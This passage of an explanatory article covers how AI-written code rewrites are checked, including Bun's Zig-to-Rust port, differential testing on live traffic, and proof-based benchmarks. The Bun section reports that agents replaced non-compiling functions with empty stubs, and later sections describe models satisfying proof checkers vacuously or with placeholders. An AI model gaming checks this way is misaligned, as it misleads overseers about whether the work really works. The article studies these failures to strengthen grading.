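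Other tests depended on the old implementation. Programmers often test one part of a system by replacing another part with a stand-in and checking that the first part calls it correctly. If the Rust version has no matching internal function, the test can't run on it. Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* warns that test suites written in a system's original language often have this problem. It recommends identifying the tests that use the system only from outside and rewriting them to run on both versions.

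Rewriting the tests creates another opportunity for mistakes. An assertion is the line of a test that states what must be true of the result. Anthropic found that more than 100 assertions had become weaker when the tests moved to Rust. Suppose a test sends a request with a forbidden setting, and the original assertion is the first of these two lines:

```python
assert status == 400 and message == "max_tokens: must be at least 1"
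assert status >= 400
```

A ported test with only the second line would pass even if the new version rejected the request with the wrong message, or crashed and returned the general error code 500. The test has the same input as before but a weaker oracle, which the number of tests and the pass rate don't show.

Running the ported tests on the old system doesn't expose the problem, because code that satisfies a strict assertion also satisfies a weaker one. Anthropic's guide therefore also recommends running the tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail, as in testing a suite with mutants. The check covers only the kinds of breakage that someone tries, so the guide also recommends having other agents compare the new assertions with the old ones.

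### Comparing both versions on live traffic

Anthropic's remedy was to send live traffic to both versions and use the Python version as the oracle. This technique is older than code-writing models. In 2016, GitHub released a library for it called Scientist, which runs the old and the new code on the same request, returns the old code's answer to the user and records any difference. Users don't notice if the new code is wrong, unless running both versions repeats a side effect such as charging a credit card.

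The comparison is harder when the system calls a language model. Claude's output is partly random, so if each version called the model separately, the replies would differ even if the versions were equivalent. According to Foma, Anthropic ran the model once and replayed its output to the Rust version. Any remaining difference in how the versions handled the reply then had to come from the code.

The comparison therefore has two parts. The first checks whether both versions turn the customer's request into the same input for the model, and the second checks whether they turn the same model reply into the same response for the customer. If the model gets the same input from both versions, each possible reply has the same probability with either one. If both versions also respond identically to each reply, customers can't tell them apart by the responses.

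One fault can cause millions of mismatches, so the next step was to group the differences. Teams of Claude agents then reproduced them, traced their causes and fixed the code, and people reviewed the work. A request with two differences still counts as a mismatch after one is fixed, so a process like this takes many rounds, and the share of matching requests can stay low for a while even as the code improves.

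Agreement on live traffic is better evidence than agreement on a test suite of the same size, because the inputs are the ones the system really receives. But even after a million randomly chosen requests without a mismatch, by the rule of three, there could still be 3,000 mismatches a day in a service with a billion daily requests. Traffic is also less varied than its volume suggests, because one customer's program may send thousands of nearly identical requests.

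The evidence applies only to traffic like that in the comparison. It doesn't cover features that nobody used during those months or requests that only an attacker would send. It also doesn't show whether the Python version was right, since a faithful port keeps the old version's mistakes, just as Excel copied Lotus 1-2-3's error of treating 1900 as a leap year.

Replaying a recording can hide differences too. Foma showed this in a small experiment, separate from Anthropic's system, with an invented reply containing a request to look up the weather in Montréal. Foma cut off the end of the reply and sent it over a local connection twice. The first time, the header gave the length of the shortened reply, so the receiving software treated the reply as complete and looked up the weather. The second time, the header gave the original length, so the software detected that the connection had closed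 too early, raised an error and did not look up the weather.

The bytes of the reply were the same both times. A replay system that calculates the length from its recording would therefore turn every interrupted reply into a complete one, and the comparison would never test how the new version handles interruptions. To test that, testers have to record how the connection ended as well as the data it carried.

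### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs and includes tools for installing packages and running tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Sumner had grown tired of fixing memory leaks and crashes one at a time, and in May 2026 had Claude translate the whole program into Rust. Bun (2026) describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. It took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and produced about a million lines of code for roughly $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. (Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.)

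Bun had an advantage over the Messages API because its test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, and tested the program from outside, without depending on functions inside the Zig code. Nobody had to port the tests, so no assertions could become weaker in translation. On Debian Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.39 million checks.

In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. On 14 May, the whole suite passed on all six platforms (Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor). Bun reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests, and that before merging the new code, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

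That check was worthwhile because the agents had already taken a shortcut. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner responded by changing the instructions for the reviewers, which were other copies of Claude. Two of them examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, new code that compiled and looked plausible freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, which would have led to the block being freed again later.

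By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. It had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, these lines are simplified from the part of Bun that reloads a web page when a programmer edits a file:

```
assert(insert(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected);   // Rust
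```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program inserts the file every time and then checks the result. Rust keeps a `debug_assert!` in debug builds but removes the whole line, including the insertion, from release builds. Reloading therefore worked in debug builds but broke for some users' projects.

Another regression affected text in UTF-16, an encoding that uses two bytes for most characters. If a certain kind of file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one and the Rust version crashed. A leftover byte probably means the file is damaged, so a specification might have allowed an error. Bun went back to ignoring the byte because the rewrite was meant to behave like the old version.

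Like the binary search error, a third regression appeared only at sizes that tests rarely reach. Bun stores long filenames in a list made of blocks. The Zig version used a block size of 2,048, but an agent had left a temporary value of 64 in the Rust code. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake from the Zig code, which tried to use a position one past the end of an array. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux didn't check for this and would have written over other memory, while the Rust version stopped with an error.

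Bun's developers didn't want complete equivalence. They say the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In a benchmark that builds the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. If memory use counts as behaviour, the two programs aren't equivalent, and the rewrite was meant to produce this difference.

At least one test rejected a change that most users would consider harmless. It gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error, to check that the program didn't crash. The Rust version needed less memory per level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether anyone relied on the error.

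### The dispute about Bun's test suite

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised the rewrite the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Kelley describes the Rust version as a million lines of unreviewed code and says Bun argues that its test suite is good enough to catch everything. Kelley asks why, in that case, the Zig version had so many bugs. If the suite missed those, Bun can't rely on it to catch the bugs in the new code.

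This criticism is partly unfair to Bun, because the test suite wasn't the only check. Two copies of Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner also read much of the code alongside the Zig original, though no person reviewed all of it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 47 commits (saved changes) on branches devoted to differences in behaviour between the Zig and Rust versions. Bun also doesn't promise that the suite catches everything, and acknowledges in its account that a change of this size was bound to break something.

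The Bun team's case for the suite is also stronger than Kelley allows, because in the rewrite the suite was checking new code. Developers fix the bugs that make tests fail, so the bugs left in the old version were ones the suite had missed. A new translation has not been through that process, and a suite that missed those bugs can still catch most of the translation's mistakes. The 972 failing files showed that there were many for it to catch.

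But the agents corrected the Rust version until every test passed, so its remaining mistakes were again ones that the suite missed. Kelley is right that passing every test is weak evidence about those mistakes. The agents could also see the tests they were trying to pass. Bun's translation stayed close to the original, file by file, which made large departures less likely and helped reviewers spot small ones. But this closeness is an assumption about how the code was written, like the competent programmer hypothesis, and the test results alone don't support it.

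Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and the Bun team reports that "barely anyone noticed". Regressions that affect most users would have appeared quickly, but one program uses only some of Bun's features. The team has also fuzzed every parser in Bun (the parts that read structured text such as code or settings files), and 100 billion runs had led to about 15 sets of fixes. Fuzzing only the new version finds crashes well, but it can't reveal that a parser returns a different answer from the old one.

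Kelley also disputes Bun's claim that the Zig version was fuzzed around the clock. He recalls the Bun team saying on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic sells the model that did the rewrite and Kelley leads Zig, the language Bun abandoned.

### A port without a ready-made suite

Most projects don't have a test suite like Bun's. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs team, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger treated every change in behaviour as a bug.

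Seven scenarios are very few for a program of that size. After all seven matched, Claude designed a larger set of tests and ran it for four nights in a row, fixing what failed. These tests found small faults that, according to the guide, no list of scenarios would have predicted. A final check compared the output of every command with the Python version's. This check covered every command, but each command may accept many inputs that nobody tried.

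### giflib

Google's security team used differential fuzzing to check a Rust replacement for giflib, a C library that many programs use to handle GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the replacement ran as fast as the original and that AI translations still required human oversight.

An image library suits this method well because it turns one file into one image without needing a network or a model's reply. The fuzzer can also try damaged and unusual files that might never occur in ordinary traffic. These files matter because attackers send them, and Google wanted to remove memory errors that attackers could exploit.

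That aim also limits how far the C version can serve as the oracle. A malicious file might make the old library write past the end of a block of memory. The C language doesn't define what happens next, so the result may be a crash, a wrong image or an attacker taking control, and it can vary from one machine to another. None of these results is worth matching, so the Rust version has to differ from the C version on this file, for example by rejecting it.

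For other damaged files, the right choice is less obvious. If the old library safely displays an image whose last few bytes are missing and the new one rejects it, the new library may be following the format more strictly, but some users' pictures will no longer open. A fuzzer can find this difference, but people have to decide whether to keep it, as they did with the odd byte in Bun.

### The Copilot runtime

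GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime in pieces. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding assistant, including in the Visual Studio Code editor. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving it from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review). During the port, the Rust code and the remaining TypeScript worked together through a standard interface, and GitHub kept releasing new versions.

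Automated tests and human reviewers checked the code, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. Agents wrote most of them, at a cost of about $120,000. The new runtime was meant to differ from the old one in speed. In GitHub's benchmarks, it was three to six times as fast when it ran as a separate process, and six to 21 times as fast when it ran inside the program that used it, an option users have to switch on.

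Replacing a system piece by piece doesn't make the tests any stronger. If each of 128 changes had an independent 1% chance of hiding a regression, the chance that at least one did would be about 72%. But when something breaks after a release, developers can look for the cause first in the few pieces that just changed, whereas Bun's team had a million new lines to consider. Sumner still preferred to replace everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and that code may never be removed.

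GitHub's approach also meant that the TypeScript reference kept changing. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's remark that the rest of the team continued to "greatly expand the runtime's capabilities and reach" during the port. Rust code that matched the TypeScript one week could differ from it the next because a colleague had added a feature to the TypeScript. A test that compares the Rust with stored answers from the earlier TypeScript will still pass.

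## Grading code by machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every permitted input if someone states precisely what to prove. A proof that a program f meets a specification S shows that S(x, f(x)) is true for every permitted input x. A proof that f is equivalent to a reference program g shows that f(x) = g(x) for every permitted x.

An equivalence proof can't reveal a mistake that the old program already had. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote in Rust the part of the Linux kernel that reads webcams' descriptions of their video formats. After some corrections, a fuzzer found no difference between the two versions in 54,019 runs. The team then looked at the size that both versions computed for the memory block for one video frame. Both versions multiplied bits per pixel by width by height in 32-bit arithmetic, then divided by 8. With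 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192, the product is 2³², which wraps to 0, so both recorded a size of zero. A proof of equivalence would only have confirmed that they agreed. To catch the mistake by proof, someone would have had to write down that the block must hold a whole frame.

### Translation validation

The usual compilers for C and Rust can translate a program into an intermediate language called LLVM IR and then rewrite it in many small steps to improve it. Proving a whole compiler correct takes a lot of work, so developers often use translation validation instead, which checks each rewritten piece of code against the original. The standard tool for LLVM is Alive2, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*.

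Alive2 checks refinement, a slightly weaker property than equivalence. New code refines old code if it gives the same result wherever the old code's behaviour is defined. Some operations, such as dividing by zero, have undefined behaviour, which means the language allows anything to happen. A compiler may therefore replace `x / x` with `1`, although the two differ when x is 0. It may not replace `1` with `x / x`, because that would add undefined behaviour. If the old code has no undefined behaviour, refinement and equivalence are the same.

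Alive2 turns both pieces of code into logical constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, the kind of program that SpotIt uses to compare database queries. Leaving aside a special rule for overflow and similar cases, the solver looks for an input x such that

$$\text{old}(x)\text{ is defined} \;\wedge\; \bigl(\text{new}(x)\text{ is undefined} \;\vee\; \text{new}(x)\neq \text{old}(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a compiler replaces `x + 1 > x` with `true`, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. If addition wraps around, a solver checking the replacement finds the counterexample x = 2,147,483,647, for which x + 1 is negative and the comparison is false. But if the original code marks the addition as never overflowing, its result for that x is undefined. The solver then proves that no counterexample exists, so the replacement is valid.

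Sometimes the solver runs out of time and reports neither a proof nor a counterexample. This "unknown" result is not evidence that the code is right or wrong. A grader that counts it as a pass may accept wrong code, but counting it as a failure will reject some correct code. Timeouts are more likely with long functions, wide integers and operations such as division, because the solver breaks arithmetic into true-or-false operations on single bits.

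Loops limit the guarantee even when the solver finishes. Alive2 replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores runs that need more. With eight copies, it could prove that two functions agree on arrays of up to eight elements and miss a mistake that affects only the ninth.

A proof by induction has no such limit, but until recently a person had to write it. Liao and colleagues had language models write the proofs in Lean. Their system proved all 74 valid changes it was given and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid changes that had no loops and used fixed-width integers, and timed out on the other ten.

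### Translations from C to Rust

The same approach works on code that a model wrote. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to translate 519 small C programs into Rust. They compiled both versions of each program to LLVM IR and had a newer model try to prove, in a proof checker called Rocq that is similar to Lean, that the Rust version refined the C version.

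One of the paper's examples is a function that copies an array, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The C and Rust versions store the copy differently, so the proof first relates both to the same abstract list. It then shows that if the two loops are about to compare the same pair of neighbours, either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next pair. By induction, the two versions agree on arrays of any length that fits in memory.

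The system proved 486 of the 519 translations (94%) and failed on seven that used features it didn't support. It reported counterexamples for the remaining 26, but the researchers found that only three were genuine. One of the three C programs stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C version processes three characters, while the Rust version goes through the whole string and crashes. Few testers would try a string of four billion characters. The other two translations crash when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C versions receive an error value. Kim and colleagues accept that some users would consider those two translations correct.

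The 23 spurious counterexamples arose because the proofs were about LLVM IR. In each case, the C source had undefined behaviour, such as an overflow, but the compiler happened to give it a specific behaviour that the Rust version didn't match. A user would have to review such counterexamples by hand.

Even so, the new system raised far fewer false alarms than VERT, an older tool that combines random tests with a check of loops up to 14 repetitions. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that the new system had proved correct, but none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 of these cases, VERT had used inputs that the function doesn't permit, such as an array paired with the wrong length.

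These were easy programs, averaging 13 lines. Proving or refuting a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Kim and colleagues also tried a 312-line image library, where the proof for reading a file took 12.6 hours and the proof for writing one took 7.0 hours.

### Verina and VeriBench

New code has no old version to compare with, so a benchmark has to supply a specification. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should do this and require a proof that the code meets it. They tried this on two collections of small Lean tasks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153 tasks). Each task has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output.

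The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Each model wrote a program and could correct it up to three times if Lean rejected it. If the program then passed the task's tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification, and received Lean's error messages after each failure. If all 50 failed, it had up to 50 more attempts to prove that the program violated the specification on some permitted input.

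| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Failed the tests | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Lean rejected the program | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

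The figure in the third row depends on how often a model could prove its code correct within a certain budget, so it is not a rate of false passes. A better prover would lower it even if the code stayed the same. On Verina, 142 of Claude's programs passed the tests. Claude proved 29 of them correct and reached no verdict on the other 113. Based on the proofs alone, anywhere from 0 to 113 of the passes could be false, or 0% to 80%. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of the 113 programs are correct, and every one they inspected was.

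### Proof rates with newer systems

The low proof rates probably had as much to do with how the researchers ran the models as with the models themselves. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval. They ran it as an agent that could inspect unfinished proofs and search Lean's mathematical library. On the 78 problems without defects, it wrote a program and proved it correct in 70 cases (90%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 72. The two benchmarks aren't equally hard, but both consist of small functions, and the gap between 15% and 90% is too large for difficulty to be the likely explanation.

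Other published rates vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. *P³* (2026) sorts proof benchmarks by which parts the model must write: the specification, the program, the proof, or some combination of these. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives an earlier result in which nine models together solved 25.4% of Verina's tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on 946 contest problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 scored 92% at writing code but only 14% at proving given code correct.

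| Benchmark | System | What it had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, up to 50 proof attempts | Program and proof | 15.3% |
| Verina | Nine earlier models combined | Program and proof | 25.4% |
| CLEVER | Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised prover | Proof | 54.0% |
| CLEVER, 78 sound problems | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | Program and proof | 89.7% |
| CLEVER, 78 sound problems | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Program and proof | 92.3% |
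| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | Proof | 13.95% |

Correctness proofs for two CLEVER problems are out of reach because they depend on unproved conjectures in number theory. One problem is to list the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence, where each even number is followed by its half and each odd number n by 3n + 1. The usual program is a few lines long and works on every number anyone has tried, but proving that it always halts would mean proving the Collatz conjecture.

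### The derangement filter

Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote specifications for six bugs from real Python projects. In each case, the project's own tests had accepted the faulty code. One bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in a function that lists the derangements of a list. A derangement is a rearrangement in which every position holds a different value from before. The function filtered candidates roughly like this:

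```python
def accepts(original, candidate):
    return all(a != b for a, b in zip(sorted(original), candidate))
```

The filter compares the candidate with a sorted copy of the original list instead of the original itself. If the original is already sorted, the two are identical, so tests that use only sorted lists can't reveal the mistake. The shortest list that reveals it is [1, 0], whose sorted copy is [0, 1]. The filter accepts [1, 0] because it differs from the sorted copy in both positions, even though it is identical to the original. It also rejects [0, 1], the only real derangement.

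The specification requires that whenever the filter accepts a candidate p for a list σ, the two differ in every position:

$$\forall \sigma, p:\quad \text{accepts}(\sigma,p) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall i:\ p_i \neq \sigma_i$$

The faulty filter violates this when σ and p are both [1, 0], and the repaired filter satisfies it for all lists. But a filter that rejects everything also satisfies it, because it never accepts a candidate. Amrollahi and colleagues chose this one-way condition because they wanted only to separate the faulty code from the repair. The condition would be a poor way to grade new code, because a model could earn full marks with `return False`. For candidates that are rearrangements of σ, replacing "implies" with "if and only if" would fix this.

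### Wrong and empty specifications

Errors in specifications are common even in benchmarks that people have checked. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen of the 80 used "and" where they needed "if ... then". Suppose a program must square positive numbers. The first of these statements is right and the second is wrong:

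- For every n, if n > 0, then f(n) = n².
- For every n, n > 0 and f(n) = n².

No program can satisfy the second statement, because it also includes the claim that every n is positive. A benchmark with this specification would fail every correct solution.

Other errors made the specifications too weak. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's references, but 34 of those proofs were for problems with a flawed reference. Those 34 programs may still be correct, but the proofs don't show that they are. Trying to write a proof exposes some errors. For example, an AI prover found a counterexample to a statement that Klaus's team had considered obviously true. In CLEVER, however, the proof stage revealed only about half of the flawed references.

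CLEVER also asks models to write specifications, and accepts one only if the model proves it equivalent to the reference. For specifications P and Q, the theorem is

$$\forall f:\quad \bigl(\forall x:\ P(f,x)\bigr) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigl(\forall x:\ Q(f,x)\bigr)$$

If no program satisfies P or Q, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f, so the theorem is true even when P and Q describe unrelated tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q separately on each input, or requiring an example of a program that satisfies each. The equivalence test also rejects good specifications. In 13 problems, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the reference, and no model-written specification ever matched the reference.

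When the model writes both the specification and the proof, it can satisfy the checker without proving anything useful. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives an example of a condition in the language Dafny that is always true. The paper proposes, as one safeguard, requiring each proof to refer to a condition from a separate specification file, but acknowledges that this wouldn't catch a condition in that file that is always true. A specification can also leave out inputs that matter. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model's precondition required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. This wrongly excluded lists where the two were equal, so a proof under that precondition doesn't cover them.

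Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier for people to review than a test suite because it states the intended property outright. That is plausible for a one-line condition, but the CLEVER audit shows that reviewers can still miss a great deal, even when experts write the specifications.

### Cost, real software and stronger tests

Specifications also take time to write. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that each one has to be written only once for a benchmark, and that their six formalisations had a median length of 28 lines. But they picked these six from about twenty attempts, and some of the others relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project. Each of the six covers only the property that the bug violated.

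Rewrites can avoid much of this effort, because a tool can generate the statement to prove from the old version. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. A tool generated the correctness condition for each one, and models produced verified translations of 97% without help. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken people more than two and a half years of work.

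Most real software is harder to specify than a textbook exercise because it spans many files, changes stored data and runs several tasks at once. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that the tools for proving such code are still immature, and don't claim that every benchmark task should require a proof. Newer benchmarks have begun to move toward real software, and the one in *P³* uses libraries from GitHub.

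The hardest objection to answer is that better tests might be enough. Amrollahi and colleagues reply, correctly, that no finite suite can cover every input, but their own examples don't show that finding the bugs required proofs. Anyone who had written down the definition of a derangement could have checked the SymPy filter on random short lists and found the mistake almost immediately. Most of the benefit came from stating the property. The proof added the assurance that the repaired filter satisfies that property on every list.

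### What a proof still depends on

The checker is rarely the weak point. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it is a small program and rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if a model makes things up when writing a proof. Graders still have to look for shortcuts. Lean's `sorry` placeholder lets a file compile with part of a proof missing, and a model could also add a convenient assumption or change the theorem. Kim and colleagues' system checks for gaps and new assumptions, and doesn't let the agent weaken the final theorem.

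A proof also depends on a formal description of how the programming language behaves. The six SymPy-style case studies use simplified Lean versions of Python functions, which don't always behave like the originals. In one, a machine-learning library should produce two rows of numbers with opposite signs. The faulty Python code copies the same row twice, but the Lean version returns only one row. Both outputs violate the specification, so the verdict is right, but another simplification could hide a bug or create one. Wayne (2026) similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a proof about a system's design doesn't guarantee that the code follows the design.

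The compiler matters too, because a proof about source code doesn't cover mistakes made in translating it to machine code. Compiler settings can also change what a program does. Klaus's team found a difference between the C and Rust versions of the webcam code because they had compiled the C code without the setting Linux uses to make integer overflow wrap around. The difference disappeared when they used that setting.

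One solution is to prove properties of the machine code directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the processor design in most PCs. The proof relies on a formal description of the processor, but not on the compiler.

Anthropic has used this approach on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Anthropic converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, so Claude had to prove that no input could cause a crash. Claude also found hundreds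 of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let a program write past the end of a block of memory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantee covers only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a formal model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design that few PCs use. Someone who compiles the same library for an x86 laptop runs different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't establish that the libraries give correct answers. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes. For the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel, OpenNET reports that Claude proved the stronger property that the code conforms to the format's published standard.
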